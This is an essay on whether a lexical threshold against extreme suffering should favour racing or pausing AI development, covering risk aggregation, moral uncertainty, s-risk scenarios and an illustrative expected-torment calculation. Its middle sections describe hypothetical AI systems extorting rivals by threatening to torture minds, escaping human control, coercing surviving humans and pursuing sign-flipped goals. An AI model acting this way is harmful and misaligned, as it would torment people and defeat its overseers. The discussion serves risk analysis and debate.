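In a web forum discussion of *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, Thornley illustrated the idea with fruit. Suppose that one apple is better than any number of oranges, and that oranges are better than bananas. Someone can have either an apple and a large pile of bananas for certain, or a large pile of oranges for certain plus a gamble that will almost certainly give them an apple but has a tiny chance of giving them one more orange instead. The second option seems better, even for someone who would never swap an apple for any number of oranges.

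Supporters of the threshold view have to reject every step of this argument, not just the one that crosses the threshold, as in the small-steps argument. They also can't use the best reply to the small-steps argument, which was to accept a whole range of thresholds at once. Torture counts as torment on every threshold in such a range and a mild headache on none, so every step raises expected torment whichever threshold is used.

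Thornley himself gives the small-steps argument less weight. In *A dilemma for lexical and Archimedean views in population axiology*, he argues that the dilemma small steps create for lexical views gives us little reason to prefer views without lexical priority, because they face a similar one. If he is right, the case against thresholds depends heavily on the argument from risk.

Bergman's scaling argument replies directly to Thornley's. Multiplying the first step by a billion gives the last row of the table, with one certain torture and 1,000 trillion wonderful lives. Thornley and Bergman agree that the steps and the whole package must be judged alike. Thornley judges each step good and concludes that the package is good, while Bergman judges the package bad and concludes that each step is bad.

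Neither judgment is very reliable. A risk of one in a billion feels like no risk at all, but someone who treats every step as riskless will take a billion of them and end up with a certainty. But nobody can picture 1,000 trillion wonderful lives, so people probably underestimate the package. Everyday choices support Thornley's side, since people knowingly accept risks far greater than one in a billion for modest benefits. Patients consent to operations that might cause unbearable pain, though they could never consent to that pain while it lasted. It would be odd if all these people were making the worst possible mistake. However, such choices usually concern risks to the people making them, and a supporter of lexical thresholds could say that they have no right to accept such risks for others.

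### Ignoring small chances

A supporter of the threshold view who wants to allow ordinary risks could treat very small chances as zero. If the cut-off is one in a million, the one-in-a-billion chance of torment in the flourishing world doesn't count, and that world is better than the dull one. Thornley's first step becomes acceptable too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls minimizing the chance of breaking an absolute rule at any cost "implausibly fanatical", and reports that Lee-Stronach combined lexical priority with ignoring small chances in 2018 to avoid this result.

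Huemer thinks that anyone with a lexical priority can give three answers about how large a chance is enough to trigger it. If any chance is enough, the priority overrides every other consideration. If only certainty is enough, the priority never applies, because almost nothing is certain. If the chance has to exceed a cut-off between zero and one, risks that are ignored because each falls below the cut-off can together exceed it.

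Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate the last problem with two skiers on different paths down a mountain. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save those ten is to shoot that skier. You believe that you should shoot a skier who is doing this deliberately but must never shoot one who doesn't know about the danger, and you can't tell which they are. Suppose you may not shoot if the chance of killing an innocent person is above 10 percent, and each skier has an independent 6 percent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either skier, but you may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 11.64 percent. If you avoid this by evaluating each shot separately, you may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with a single bullet that passes through both.

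The same thing happens with torment on a larger scale. Suppose a government ignores any chance of torment below one in a million, and every year its officials make ten million decisions that each have a 0.9-in-a-million chance of putting someone in torment. The officials would never have to consider torment, but about nine people a year would suffer it.

Huemer argues that applying the cut-off to the total risk from all of someone's actions would be too restrictive, using the example of a rule that courts must never knowingly punish innocent people. Even if juries convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the cut-off, millions of trials will push the total above it, and the courts would have to close. Counting only the risks that each juror has personally taken would hold jurors in the same trial to different standards. With a 5 percent cut-off, a juror who once convicted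 someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence might need 99 percent certainty in the next trial, while a first-time juror needs only 95 percent.

Another response is to limit the risk to each individual. In the government example, each citizen's chance of torment might be tiny even though the total risk isn't. Huemer shows that such a limit can lead to terrible choices. If nobody may run a risk of more than 10 percent, then an act with a 10.1 percent chance of torturing one person is forbidden. But it would be permissible, for large enough benefits, to randomly choose one of ten groups of a million people and torture everyone in it, because each person's risk would be exactly 10 percent. The expected number of victims would be a million, compared with about 0.1 for the forbidden act.

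Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that cut-offs make choices depend on how someone describes the world. Suppose the cut-off is one in ten million, and a laboratory has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that would cause torment. That chance counts if we treat the accident as a single event, but not if we list a hundred ways it could happen, each with a chance of one in a hundred million. Barrington also points out that someone who ignores small chances will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and won't care how bad the ignored outcome is. In the comparison of A and B, a cut-off slightly above one in a million would make A equally good whether it threatened a billion person-years of torment or a billion billion.

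Cut-offs also seem arbitrary, since nobody can explain why one in a million should be the right number. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a cut-off from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, a bet that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates a bet that pays $1 if it lands heads. Tarsney imagines someone who has a ticket to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any displeasure, then painting dominates going to the game exactly when the chance of having promised is at least one half.

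This gives people who believe in absolute duties a very high but non-arbitrary cut-off. It doesn't help supporters of the threshold view, though. Tarsney's cut-off exists because painting might turn out to fulfil a duty, which is better than any game. The dull world can't turn out better than a flourishing world without torment. So the dull world doesn't stochastically dominate the flourishing world unless torment is certain, and stochastic dominance wouldn't forbid even a 99 percent chance of torment.

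Another way to allow small risks, without a cut-off, is to limit how much happiness can be worth. Suppose that all the happiness in the world is worth at most 100 and a year of torment is worth −1,000. No amount of happiness could then make up for one certain year of torment, but enough happiness could justify a risk of up to 10 percent. The rule behind Bergman's scaling argument would no longer hold, because multiplying the happiness in a world by ten billion would not multiply its value by ten billion. But saving a life would matter less if many other lives were already going well, which is hard to believe.

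The limit on happiness also stops helping when populations are large. In a world of a trillion people, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of a year of torment, the expected torment is 1,000 person-years, which is worth −1,000,000. Since happiness could contribute at most 100, any future with more than a tenth of a person-year of expected torment would be bad. For choices about humanity's future, including racing and pausing, this approach therefore leads to almost the same conclusions as the threshold view.

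Huemer advises giving up lexical priority and assigning every consideration a large but finite weight. If something has weight W when it is certain, it has weight p × W when its chance is p. If a year of torment is as bad as losing a trillion happy years, a one-in-a-billion chance of it is as bad as losing 1,000 happy years, and the flourishing world is better by nearly 790 billion happy years. Small risks always keep some weight, so they add up correctly over millions of decisions. But enough happiness can then make up for torment, which Bergman set out to deny.

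### A one percent credence in the threshold view

Someone who rejects the threshold view may still be unable to ignore it, because few people are completely certain about ethics. One online commenter, who found the view only plausible, said that even a small credence in it should let it dominate a person's morality.

Consider someone who is 99 percent confident in classical utilitarianism, on which a year of torment is as bad as 1,000 happy years are good. The remaining 1 percent of their credence is in the threshold view, on which a year of torment is worth −H, as in the hyperreal model. Many philosophers think that in cases of moral uncertainty, people should multiply the value of an option according to each theory by their credence in the theory and add up the results. The expected badness of a year of torment is then

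0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × H = 990 + 0.01H,

which, like H, is larger than every real number. No finite amount of happiness can make up for it, so this person should act as if they were certain of the threshold view. A credence of one in a trillion would have the same effect.

The calculation assumes that a happy year is worth the same on both theories. We could assume instead that a year of torment is worth −1,000 on both. A happy year is then worth 1 according to classical utilitarianism and an infinitesimal 1,000/H according to the threshold view, so its expected value is barely more than 0.99. About 1,010 happy years make up for a year of torment, compared with 1,000 on classical utilitarianism alone, so the threshold view has hardly any influence.

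Measuring value this way can also let a much less likely theory override the threshold view. For someone who is 99 percent confident in the threshold view and gives classical utilitarianism the remaining 1 percent, a happy year is worth barely more than 0.01, and 100,000 happy years make up for a year of torment. This person should accept trades they are almost certain are wrong. Bergman says he isn't fully confident in any moral view, so he would need a reason to measure value in happy years instead of years of torment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about how to compare value across theories, and some think it can't be done.

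Several replies avoid these comparisons. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden argue that what people ought to do doesn't depend on which moral theories they believe, so a small credence in the threshold view doesn't change what they ought to do. Many others find it implausible that a person's moral beliefs make no difference.

Another proposal is that people should follow the theory they have most confidence in. But this makes too much depend on how they count theories. Someone might divide 98 percent of their credence equally among a hundred versions of classical utilitarianism, each with a different exchange rate between happiness and torment, and give 2 percent to a single version of the threshold view. They would then have to follow the threshold view. Johan Gustafsson once defended the proposal but has abandoned it because following it can lead to a series of choices that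 is worse in expectation than another available series, according to every theory the person believes possible.

People could also give each theory votes in proportion to their credence in it. With 1 percent credence, the threshold view would get 1 percent of the votes and could rarely change a decision. But voting can fail to account for how much is at stake. If someone had 49 percent credence that an animal species matters morally, a majority vote could let them cause enormous harm to those animals for a trivial human benefit.

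Even if infinite stakes take priority, theories other than the threshold view have them too. Huemer reports that Cardinal Newman considered a single minor sin worse than any amount of worldly suffering, and that some religious thinkers hold that life has infinite value, so death is worse than any suffering. Most people who give the threshold view a small credence should probably give these views some credence too. A doctor who could end a dying patient's torment with a lethal injection would then have infinitely strong reasons both for and against giving it. To decide, the doctor would have to compare one infinite value with another and estimate which of several very unlikely theories is the least unlikely.

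## Whether human-controlled or AI-controlled futures hold more torment

Most advocates of a pause want to give safety researchers time to catch up, so that people can keep control of AI as it becomes more capable. They usually assume that a human-controlled future would be far better than an AI-controlled one, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own. A supporter of the threshold view can't assume this, because both kinds of future could contain a great deal of torment.

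*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes most of the ways the future could come to contain torment. It cites an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. A cause of torment that affected one in a trillion of them would still have more than a thousand victims for every person alive today. The evidence about such causes comes from human history, animal evolution and today's AI models, and applying it to a future full of digital minds takes a good deal of guesswork.

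### Threats and conflict between AI systems

An AI system that didn't care about people might kill them all as a side effect of something else, which would cause little torment if it happened quickly. Large-scale torment is more likely if someone has a use for it, such as making threats.

If two AI systems compete for the same resources and one has the goal of protecting people, the other could threaten to create millions of suffering minds unless the first gives way. Sotala and Gloor call this extortion, and they warn that giving an AI system the goal of reducing suffering could backfire by giving its rivals a reason to create some. Threats are especially important for the threshold view because whoever makes them will choose what the victim most wants to avoid. An AI system that followed this view would be an ideal target, since it would give up any amount of happiness to prevent a little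 torment.

According to *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, a post about how to campaign against dangerous AI, a rival AI that threatens to torture people in order to influence a system aligned with human values might have to carry out some of the torture to make its threat credible. The post concludes that aligning just one AI system with human values would do more harm than good, because it would give other systems a reason to torture people. That conclusion is too strong. Rivals gain from threats only if the target gives in often enough, so they would gain little by threatening a system known never to give in. A system much stronger than its rivals could also stop them.

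People have often used torture to get what they want. The post's example is Hernán Cortés, who tortured Aztecs to break local resistance while competing with other Spaniards for the conquest. But nobody has seen AI systems extort each other by hurting conscious beings. The post also quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin's claim that all models "tend to do better if you threaten them". Even if Brin is right, a model that responds to threats won't necessarily make threats itself.

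The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that works on s-risks, studies how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in current language models. These traits matter because a spiteful system might carry out a threat even when it gained nothing. The Center also studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that leave no side worse off. For example, two systems might arrange to direct any threats at something worthless instead of at conscious beings. The bargaining would go as before, but nobody would be hurt if it failed.

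### Digital minds that suffer as they work

Pain evolved because it guides behavior, and Sotala and Gloor suggest it may be the simplest way to guide behavior. An AI system that built robots or software agents to work for it might therefore make them capable of pain, if that were the most efficient way to get the work done. Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, calls such agents suffering subroutines.

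These workers might feel little pleasure alongside their pain. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson suggested that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while joy makes people play and explore, which builds their skills and friendships over time. Sotala and Gloor infer that fear in its workers might be useful to an AI system but joy might not, since the system would supply them with everything they needed for their tasks.

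An AI system might also create conscious minds for research. It could simulate people in detail to study their psychology and delete them afterwards, or simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how common intelligent life is elsewhere. Simulating evolution could reproduce hundreds of millions of years of wild animal suffering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime".

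Nobody knows whether software can suffer. Sotala and Gloor point out that if very simple algorithms can, an AI system indifferent to suffering might accidentally create vast numbers of suffering minds. Such accidents would be rarer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed. Many of these minds might also suffer only mildly, since a pain only has to be strong enough to change behavior, and an engineer could make it feel like an itch. But an accurate simulation of evolution would reproduce whatever torment the real animals went through.

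People could also create suffering digital minds. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that future civilizations, whoever is in charge, might have trillions of artificial minds doing computational labor under terrible conditions. Sotala and Gloor write that an AI system programmed to care only about humans, or only about minds very like ours, could be as indifferent to these workers as one that cared about nobody. Human control would protect these minds only if the people in control cared about them.

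### People kept alive under coercion

*Less Capable Misaligned ASIs Imply More Suffering* argues that a barely superhuman AI system would cause far more suffering than a very powerful one, which could defeat humanity quickly and would have no need for people. The weaker system would have to fight a long, crude war, and it might then use the survivors as labor or as models for predicting human behavior. A badly chosen goal could have a similar result. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* gives the example of an AI system that follows the command to keep humans alive by trapping them in an unbearable existence.

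Conquerors have often forced people to work for them, and traders shipped nearly 12 million Africans into slavery across the Atlantic. But an AI system capable of defeating humanity could probably soon build robots that worked better than terrified people, so it might not force people to work for long.

The argument implies that limiting how far a superintelligent system may exceed human abilities, as in OpenAI's proposal and others like it, could raise the risk of torment. A limited system that escaped control might still need people. But it would also be less likely to escape or to win a conflict with humans, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

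### Goals that are almost right

An AI system with completely alien goals would have no particular reason to create minds like ours. One whose goals were almost right might fill the universe with them, and a single mistake in those goals could make their lives terrible. Sotala and Gloor call this flawed realization, a term they take from Bostrom. They mention that people in Victorian London opposed anesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper sexual dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI system that learned human values from records of such attitudes could decide that some ideal of purity matters more than agony, and enforce that ideal everywhere.

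A tiny error could also reverse an AI's goal. If a system tries to maximize V, a complete description of what people value, an accidental minus sign would make it maximize −V, which might mean creating the worst world it could find. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed never giving a system a complete description of human values, so that it lacks the information to work out which worlds people would find worse than death.

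All of this is speculation, but it could count against a short pause. Suppose researchers have no idea how to give AI systems human values without a pause, and the first superintelligence kills everyone quickly. With two more years, they might get the values almost right. Almost anyone who cares about happiness would call that progress, but a supporter of the threshold view might think it made things worse. A pause long enough to get the values right would avoid the problem. Sotala and Gloor still expect work on aligning AI with human values to reduce s-risks in general, because most people don't want anyone to suffer enormously. They also recommend research on fallback goals, which are simple, unambitious goals that an AI system would adopt if its main goals failed a safety check.

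### Cruelty and permanent dictatorship

There is much better evidence that people can be cruel than that AI systems will be. Romans watched gladiators who were forced to fight, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tortured members for what it called impure thoughts. Many people still want criminals to suffer severely. Sotala and Gloor worry about what such people could do with better technology. A government could keep prisoners alive indefinitely to keep punishing them. Computer games already let a player kill thousands of characters, and future games might include characters that can suffer.

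They also consider a superintelligence that gives everyone alive a planet or a galaxy to rule as they like. If one in a million of today's eight billion people tortured their subjects, there would be 8,000 planets or galaxies of torture. Most people would be decent, but that would not help the victims.

A dictatorship could torment people for much longer than an individual sadist could. Past tyrannies ended when rulers died, subordinates rebelled or foreign armies invaded. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Tomasik points out that computers, unlike kings, can reprogram their servants to want to obey. He also thinks AI could allow far better surveillance than was possible in the 1940s, so a country with a monopoly on superintelligence might keep that monopoly without drastic measures. Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian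 regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, alongside extinction.

If such a regime kept 100,000 prisoners in torment for ten million years, it would cause a trillion person-years of torment. It is much less certain that a regime would do this than that it could. A ruler who could detect every plot in advance wouldn't need torture to extract confessions or frighten opponents. Torment under such a ruler would depend mostly on whether the ruler was vindictive, and a single vindictive ruler whom nobody could remove would be enough to cause it.

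### Competition and industrial farming

People could remain in charge and still cause torment that hardly anyone wants. In arms races and highly competitive markets, those who refuse to sacrifice their values can lose to those who do. Bostrom imagines an economy in which most minds are copies of human brains running on computers and working constantly. If anxious minds are more productive than happy ones, employers who use happy ones will go out of business. He compares the lives of these workers to running up a steep treadmill for 49 years until death. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that such workers would generally be happy, but as Sotala and Gloor point out, this depends on happy workers being more productive. If they are, competition would make workers happier.

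The best evidence concerns how people treat animals. In 2012, people slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food, many of them raised in factory farms that maximize production at the animals' expense. If one in a thousand spent a single day in torment, that would add up to about 186,000 years of torment. Nobody knows the real proportion, but factory farming shows that ordinary people will tolerate enormous suffering for cheaper food.

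Ben West, whose argument Sotala and Gloor retell, replies that people who act cruelly are usually "not evil, just lazy". Farmers confine hens because it is cheap. If meat grown from cells became cheaper, factory farming could disappear, much as machines reduced the demand for slaves. West admits that the desire for efficiency could also cause new suffering, because a company would use software that suffers whenever it was the cheapest option.

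*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) argues that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could lock in our moral blind spots. If a superintelligence had adopted the values of 2012, it might have run factory farms indefinitely. On this argument, researchers could fully solve the technical problem of control and still cause suffering on a large scale.

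Carl Shulman offers a more hopeful argument. Future civilizations might spend some of their resources on computers designed to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. Even slightly benevolent civilizations would produce more pleasure than suffering, so the total would probably be good. This may reassure a classical utilitarian but not a supporter of the threshold view, because the pleasure doesn't reduce T. The ability to produce suffering so efficiently could even increase T, since someone might use it for extortion.

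### Tomasik's 52 percent

Several of these causes could operate whether humans or AI are in control. People are sometimes compassionate, which an AI system might not be, but they are also sometimes sadistic, and they might create far more minds than an AI would. Tomasik's *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions* gives a 52 percent chance that human-controlled AI would result in less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI.

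He also gave a 72 percent chance that space colonization by humanity or its successors would cause more suffering than it prevents, and a 50 percent chance that faster innovation would increase suffering in the far future. He calls these "quick intuitive guesses". The most recent work he cites is from 2016, so the guesses predate modern language models and the present AI race.

Tomasik's guess is about suffering in general, but he leans towards a threshold. He counts burning to death among the pains beyond it and thinks small everyday pains hardly matter. In his altruistic decisions, he gives about 90 percent of the weight to negative utilitarianism focused on extreme suffering and the rest to other values, including happiness.

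The figure is weak evidence of how much better or worse human control would be. Suppose human control has a 52 percent chance of preventing a billion person-years of torment and a 48 percent chance of causing two billion more. It would then probably reduce torment but increase the expected amount by 440 million person-years. A supporter of the threshold view needs to know the size of the difference as well as its direction, and Tomasik gives only the direction.

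By contrast, Pablo Stafforini's *My beliefs, updated* gives only a 5 percent chance that Stafforini would believe, after thinking about it for another ten years, that human-controlled AI would result in less expected suffering. One possible reason is that people would fill the universe with more minds than an AI system would, and some of them would suffer. Someone who thinks that happiness can offset torment might welcome those minds anyway. Neither number is a safe basis for policy when two thoughtful people put almost the same proposition at 52 and 5 percent.

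### What a pause would change

Magnus Vinding defended lexical priority without a sharp threshold in his reply to Gustafsson. In *Thoughts on AI pause* (2024), he criticizes talk of "doom" and "non-doom" that assumes humanity either loses control of AI and goes extinct, which is bad, or keeps control, which is good. He thinks this isn't accurate even as a first approximation, and cites Tomasik's 52 percent as an example of a very different view. He considers horrific human-controlled futures about as urgent to prevent as horrific AI-controlled ones.

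He doubts that any realistic pause would clearly be beneficial, on his own values or on almost any others that count everyone equally, and he thinks most advocates are overconfident. He doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause, but he would rather see people work directly on preventing the worst AI failures or persuade others to give s-risks more attention. A pause could still be useful despite his doubt about human control, because it could also give people time to agree on rules for digital minds or to replace factory farming. These changes would help in a human-controlled future, but only if people made them during the pause.

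A pause could also make conflict between AI systems more likely, because companies and countries behind the leaders would have time to catch up and there might be more rival systems when development resumed. However, Sotala and Gloor expect arms races to make it harder to align AI with human values, so they favor measures against such races. Which effect is larger depends on whether a pause ends in cooperation or in a new race with more participants.

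Some people support a pause mainly to prevent suffering. One supporter of the campaign group PauseAI has written that they want to prevent intense suffering from powerful AI much more than they want to prevent extinction. These priorities don't require a lexical threshold, since someone who gave intense suffering a very large but finite weight could share them.

Organizations that work on s-risks have mostly concentrated on other questions. The *Center on Long-Term Risk Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* warns that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences, so the Center develops ways to tell whether measures, including its own, would reduce s-risks or make them worse. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* recommends checking whether existing proposals for governing AI would reduce suffering, and changing them where they wouldn't. It addresses anyone who gives suffering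 serious weight, whether or not they accept a lexical threshold. Such a check of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have to cover what governments may do with existing AI, because a limit on training new models wouldn't stop a dictator from using current ones for surveillance.

### Campaigning on the fear of hell

*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* assumes that the race is dangerous and discusses how to make leaders slow down. Leaders have carried on despite hearing that AI might kill everyone. The post suggests that this is because they are used to seeing the power to kill as an advantage and want it before their rivals have it. An AI that kept people in constant pain would be harder to see as a prize. Leaders might imagine their own children living under it, just as medieval nobles imagined hell and paid for monasteries to escape it.

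The post also considers selfish leaders who hope that fast progress will let them live forever. If they expect to die otherwise, a reckless race may seem worth the risk because they have little to lose. The race looks much worse if it might also lead to endless torment. This argument does not depend on a threshold, because even a selfish person who would accept some pain for enough pleasure could think the chance of torment too high. The post does compare building AI that can cause sustained human suffering to using torture, which it says is never acceptable, but this comparison supports a ban on certain acts rather than a ranking of outcomes.

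According to the post, torment is less likely than extinction, but warnings about it are more likely to persuade powerful people. Readers doubted this. One didn't believe that leaders ignore extinction warnings because the deaths of their children and grandchildren don't sound bad enough. The reader also said that torment is even more speculative than extinction, and that comparisons with hell would make the warnings sound like religion dressed up as science. Another commenter replied that the target audience includes the Trump administration, where religious associations might help, and that when Altman told the Senate that AI might kill everyone, people thought he meant job losses.

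The PauseAI supporter draws the opposite conclusion about campaigning. They care more about suffering, but they think talking about extinction persuades the public better and is less likely to backfire. Nobody seems to have tested either message on the leaders concerned, so both sides are guessing about what frightens them.

According to the post, fear of hell in the Middle Ages led nobles to go on crusades as well as pay for monasteries. Leaders terrified of an AI hell might stop building AI, but they might also try to build it before an enemy could create that hell.

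### Racing against a tyrant

Advocates of racing want a lasting advantage for their own country, but a rival government could gain it instead. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think this advantage might amount to control of the whole world, including Leopold Aschenbrenner (*The free world must prevail*, 2024). If the rival tortured its opponents and nobody could ever overthrow it, it could cause more torment than all past tyrannies combined. Someone who expects this of a rival but not of their own government has a strong reason to race, especially if they hold the threshold view.

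The argument assumes that the winner gets lasting power over everyone else. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Others think spies would soon steal any advantage. If these skeptics are right, a rival that won the race could not rule the world, but it could still use AI to make its rule at home permanent. It might be able to do that even if it lost, since surveillance and automated policing may require much less than superintelligence. Beating the rival would therefore mostly protect people outside its borders, unless the winner used its lead to overthrow the rival regime.

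The winner could also become a tyrant. A government that starts the race as a democracy might end it with soldiers and police who can't refuse orders, and elections would then depend on the goodwill of whoever gave the orders. Tomasik notes that the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 and didn't use them to destroy the Soviet Union. That is some evidence that a democracy can have overwhelming power without abusing it. But the monopoly lasted only a few years, and the president still needed the cooperation of people who could have refused.

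Sadistic people may reach the top more often in dictatorships, as some who are optimistic about human control argue. If so, a democracy that won the race would be less likely to cause torment. But racing also makes war and loss of control more likely, and people in those futures could be in torment too. Dividing control of superintelligence among several governments would make it harder for any one to become a tyrant, but it could also create rival AI systems that might threaten each other with torment.

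## Racing or pausing under three rules

Comparing racing with pausing requires probabilities for these dangers. Nobody has reliable ones, so the following table uses invented numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. In the flourishing future, people and other minds live well and nobody is in torment. In the extinction future, everyone dies painlessly and nothing that can suffer takes their place. The torment future contains 10¹² person-years of torment, as much as the ten-million-year dictatorship with 100,000 prisoners.

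| Future | Chance if racing | Chance if pausing | Person-years of torment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 70.0% | 90.0% | 0 |
| Painless extinction | 29.9% | 9.8% | 0 |
| Torment | 0.1% | 0.2% | 10¹² |

In this example, a pause makes extinction far less likely because researchers have more time to make AI safe. But it doubles the chance of torment, because more worlds survive and torment can arise in any of them.

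Expected torment is 0.001 × 10¹² = 10⁹ person-years for racing and 0.002 × 10¹² = 2 × 10⁹ for pausing. Racing is therefore better on the threshold view, even though flourishing is 20 percentage points more likely after a pause.

Under maximin, racing and pausing tie because both could end in the torment future. If racing's torment future were even slightly larger than pausing's, maximin would favor pausing.

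For a classical utilitarian, let flourishing be worth 1, extinction 0 and torment −100. The expected values are:

- Racing: 0.70 × 1 + 0.299 × 0 + 0.001 × (−100) = 0.60
- Pausing: 0.90 × 1 + 0.098 × 0 + 0.002 × (−100) = 0.70

So a classical utilitarian with these values would pause.

### Finite weights that favor racing

The −100, like the probabilities, is made up. If the torment future is worth −w, racing is worth 0.70 − 0.001w and pausing 0.90 − 0.002w. The two are equal when w is 200, and racing is better when w is higher. At a weight of 1,000, racing is worth −0.30 and pausing −1.10. A classical utilitarian who gives torment a weight above 200 should race, just like someone who holds the threshold view, so you can't tell from the choice which view a person holds.

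Whether 200 is an extreme weight depends on how much happiness the flourishing future contains. Suppose it contains 10¹⁵ happy years, enough for ten billion people to live for 100,000 years. A weight of 200 makes one person-year of torment as bad as 200,000 happy years are good. Some people who reject a threshold might accept that rate for the worst torture. But if the flourishing future contains 10²⁰ happy years, the same weight implies a rate of 20 billion to one. So whether a given rate favors racing depends on how large a good future could be.

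The weight required also depends on the gap between the two chances of torment. If they were 0.0001 percent for racing and 0.0002 percent for pausing, racing would still have half the expected torment, so the threshold view would still favor it. A finite weight would have to exceed 200,000 to favor racing.

### Swapping the chances of torment

Now suppose the chance of torment is 0.2 percent for racing and 0.1 percent for pausing, with the chances of extinction adjusted by 0.1 percentage points so that the probabilities still add up to 100 percent. The threshold view now favors pausing, since racing has twice the expected torment.

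| Rule | Original numbers | Chances of torment swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold view | Racing | Pausing |
| Maximin | Tie | Tie |
| Classical utilitarianism, torment worth −100 | Pausing (0.70 to 0.60) | Pausing (0.80 to 0.50) |
| Classical utilitarianism, torment worth −1,000 | Racing (−0.30 to −1.10) | Pausing (−0.10 to −1.30) |

Changes of a tenth of a percentage point were enough to reverse the threshold view's verdict.

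Anyone who prefers the original numbers has to explain why torment would be more likely after a pause, and the additional surviving worlds explain only part of the increase. With racing, 70.1 percent of worlds survive, and about 1 in 700 of those ends in torment. If the same proportion of the 90.2 percent that survive a pause ended in torment, the chance of torment would be about 0.13 percent, not 0.2 percent. The rest of the increase assumes that a pause also makes surviving worlds more likely to end in torment, perhaps by strengthening authoritarian governments. Even without that assumption, racing has less expected torment. The threshold view would favor a pause only if pausing cut the proportion of surviving worlds that end in torment by more than 22 percent.

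The flourishing future may also contain torment, since people in a good world could still have cluster headaches or terrible accidents. Suppose that this future lasts 10¹⁵ person-years and that one in 100,000 of them is a year of torment, for a total of 10¹⁰ years of torment. With the swapped numbers, expected torment is then 0.70 × 10¹⁰ + 2 × 10⁹ = 9 × 10⁹ for racing and 0.90 × 10¹⁰ + 10⁹ = 10¹⁰ for pausing. Racing again has less expected torment, although the torment future is half as likely after a pause, because racing is less likely to lead to the flourishing future and the torment it would contain.

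### People who are in torment now

A pause also prolongs extreme pain if superintelligence would cure the diseases that cause it. If a million people are in torment at any moment and pausing delays the cures by ten years, the pause adds 10⁷ person-years of torment.

This is as bad as a 1-in-100,000 chance of the torment future, since 10⁷ divided by 10¹² is 0.00001. If a pause lowers the chance of that future by less than this, the threshold view favors racing. With the swapped numbers, a pause lowers the chance by 100 in 100,000, which prevents 100 times as much expected torment as the delay adds. But if a pause lowered the chance by only 1 in 200,000, it would prevent 5 million expected person-years of torment and add 10 million.

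The figure of a million people is a guess. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that 170,000 people die every day, but he doesn't estimate how many of them are in extreme pain. At that rate, about 620 million people would die in ten years, and 10⁷ person-years of torment would average about six days each. Many people die with much less pain, and others suffer for months. Including animals could make the total far larger.

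The cut-off of 1 in 100,000 also depends on the size of the torment future. If that future contained 10¹⁵ person-years, lowering its chance by 1 in 100 million would be enough to justify the ten-year pause. If it contained only 10⁹, the pause would have to lower the chance by 1 in 100. Shorter pauses need smaller reductions. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced would add about 115,000 person-years if it postponed the cures by six weeks, which is as bad as about a 1 in 9 million chance of the original torment future.

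Racing might not end present suffering as soon as this calculation assumes, because cures have to reach the people who need them, and a government that controlled superintelligence might not share them.

### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people alive today. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 more years to live on average. If its launch succeeded, medicine could keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching immediately instead of never raises life expectancy when

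(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Waiting can make the operation safer, so Bostrom also calculates the best time for it. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch (1 in 40), m₁ the risk after a successful one (1 in 1,400), and p₀ the risk of extinction from launching today. If safety research reduces the risk of extinction at a constant rate r, the best delay is

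t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Take the 29.9 percent from the invented table for p₀ and suppose that research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, so that r is about 0.105. The best delay is then about 4.5 years, when the risk of extinction has fallen to about 19 percent. Another year would reduce it by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and most of them would have lived to benefit from a launch. A ten-year delay would bring the risk down to about 10 percent, close to the table's figure for pausing, but by this measure it is too long.

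Bostrom's other versions add factors such as a preference for earlier benefits, a better quality of life after the launch, and safety tests. Most favor delays of a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing highly capable AI quickly and then pausing briefly before putting it to full use. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads this as mostly an argument for rushing, but Bostrom says his analysis by itself does not support any particular policy.

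None of his models includes a fate worse than death. He defines doom as human extinction, and the value of a year of life varies but is always positive. He also sets aside digital minds with moral status as one of several "arcane" matters.

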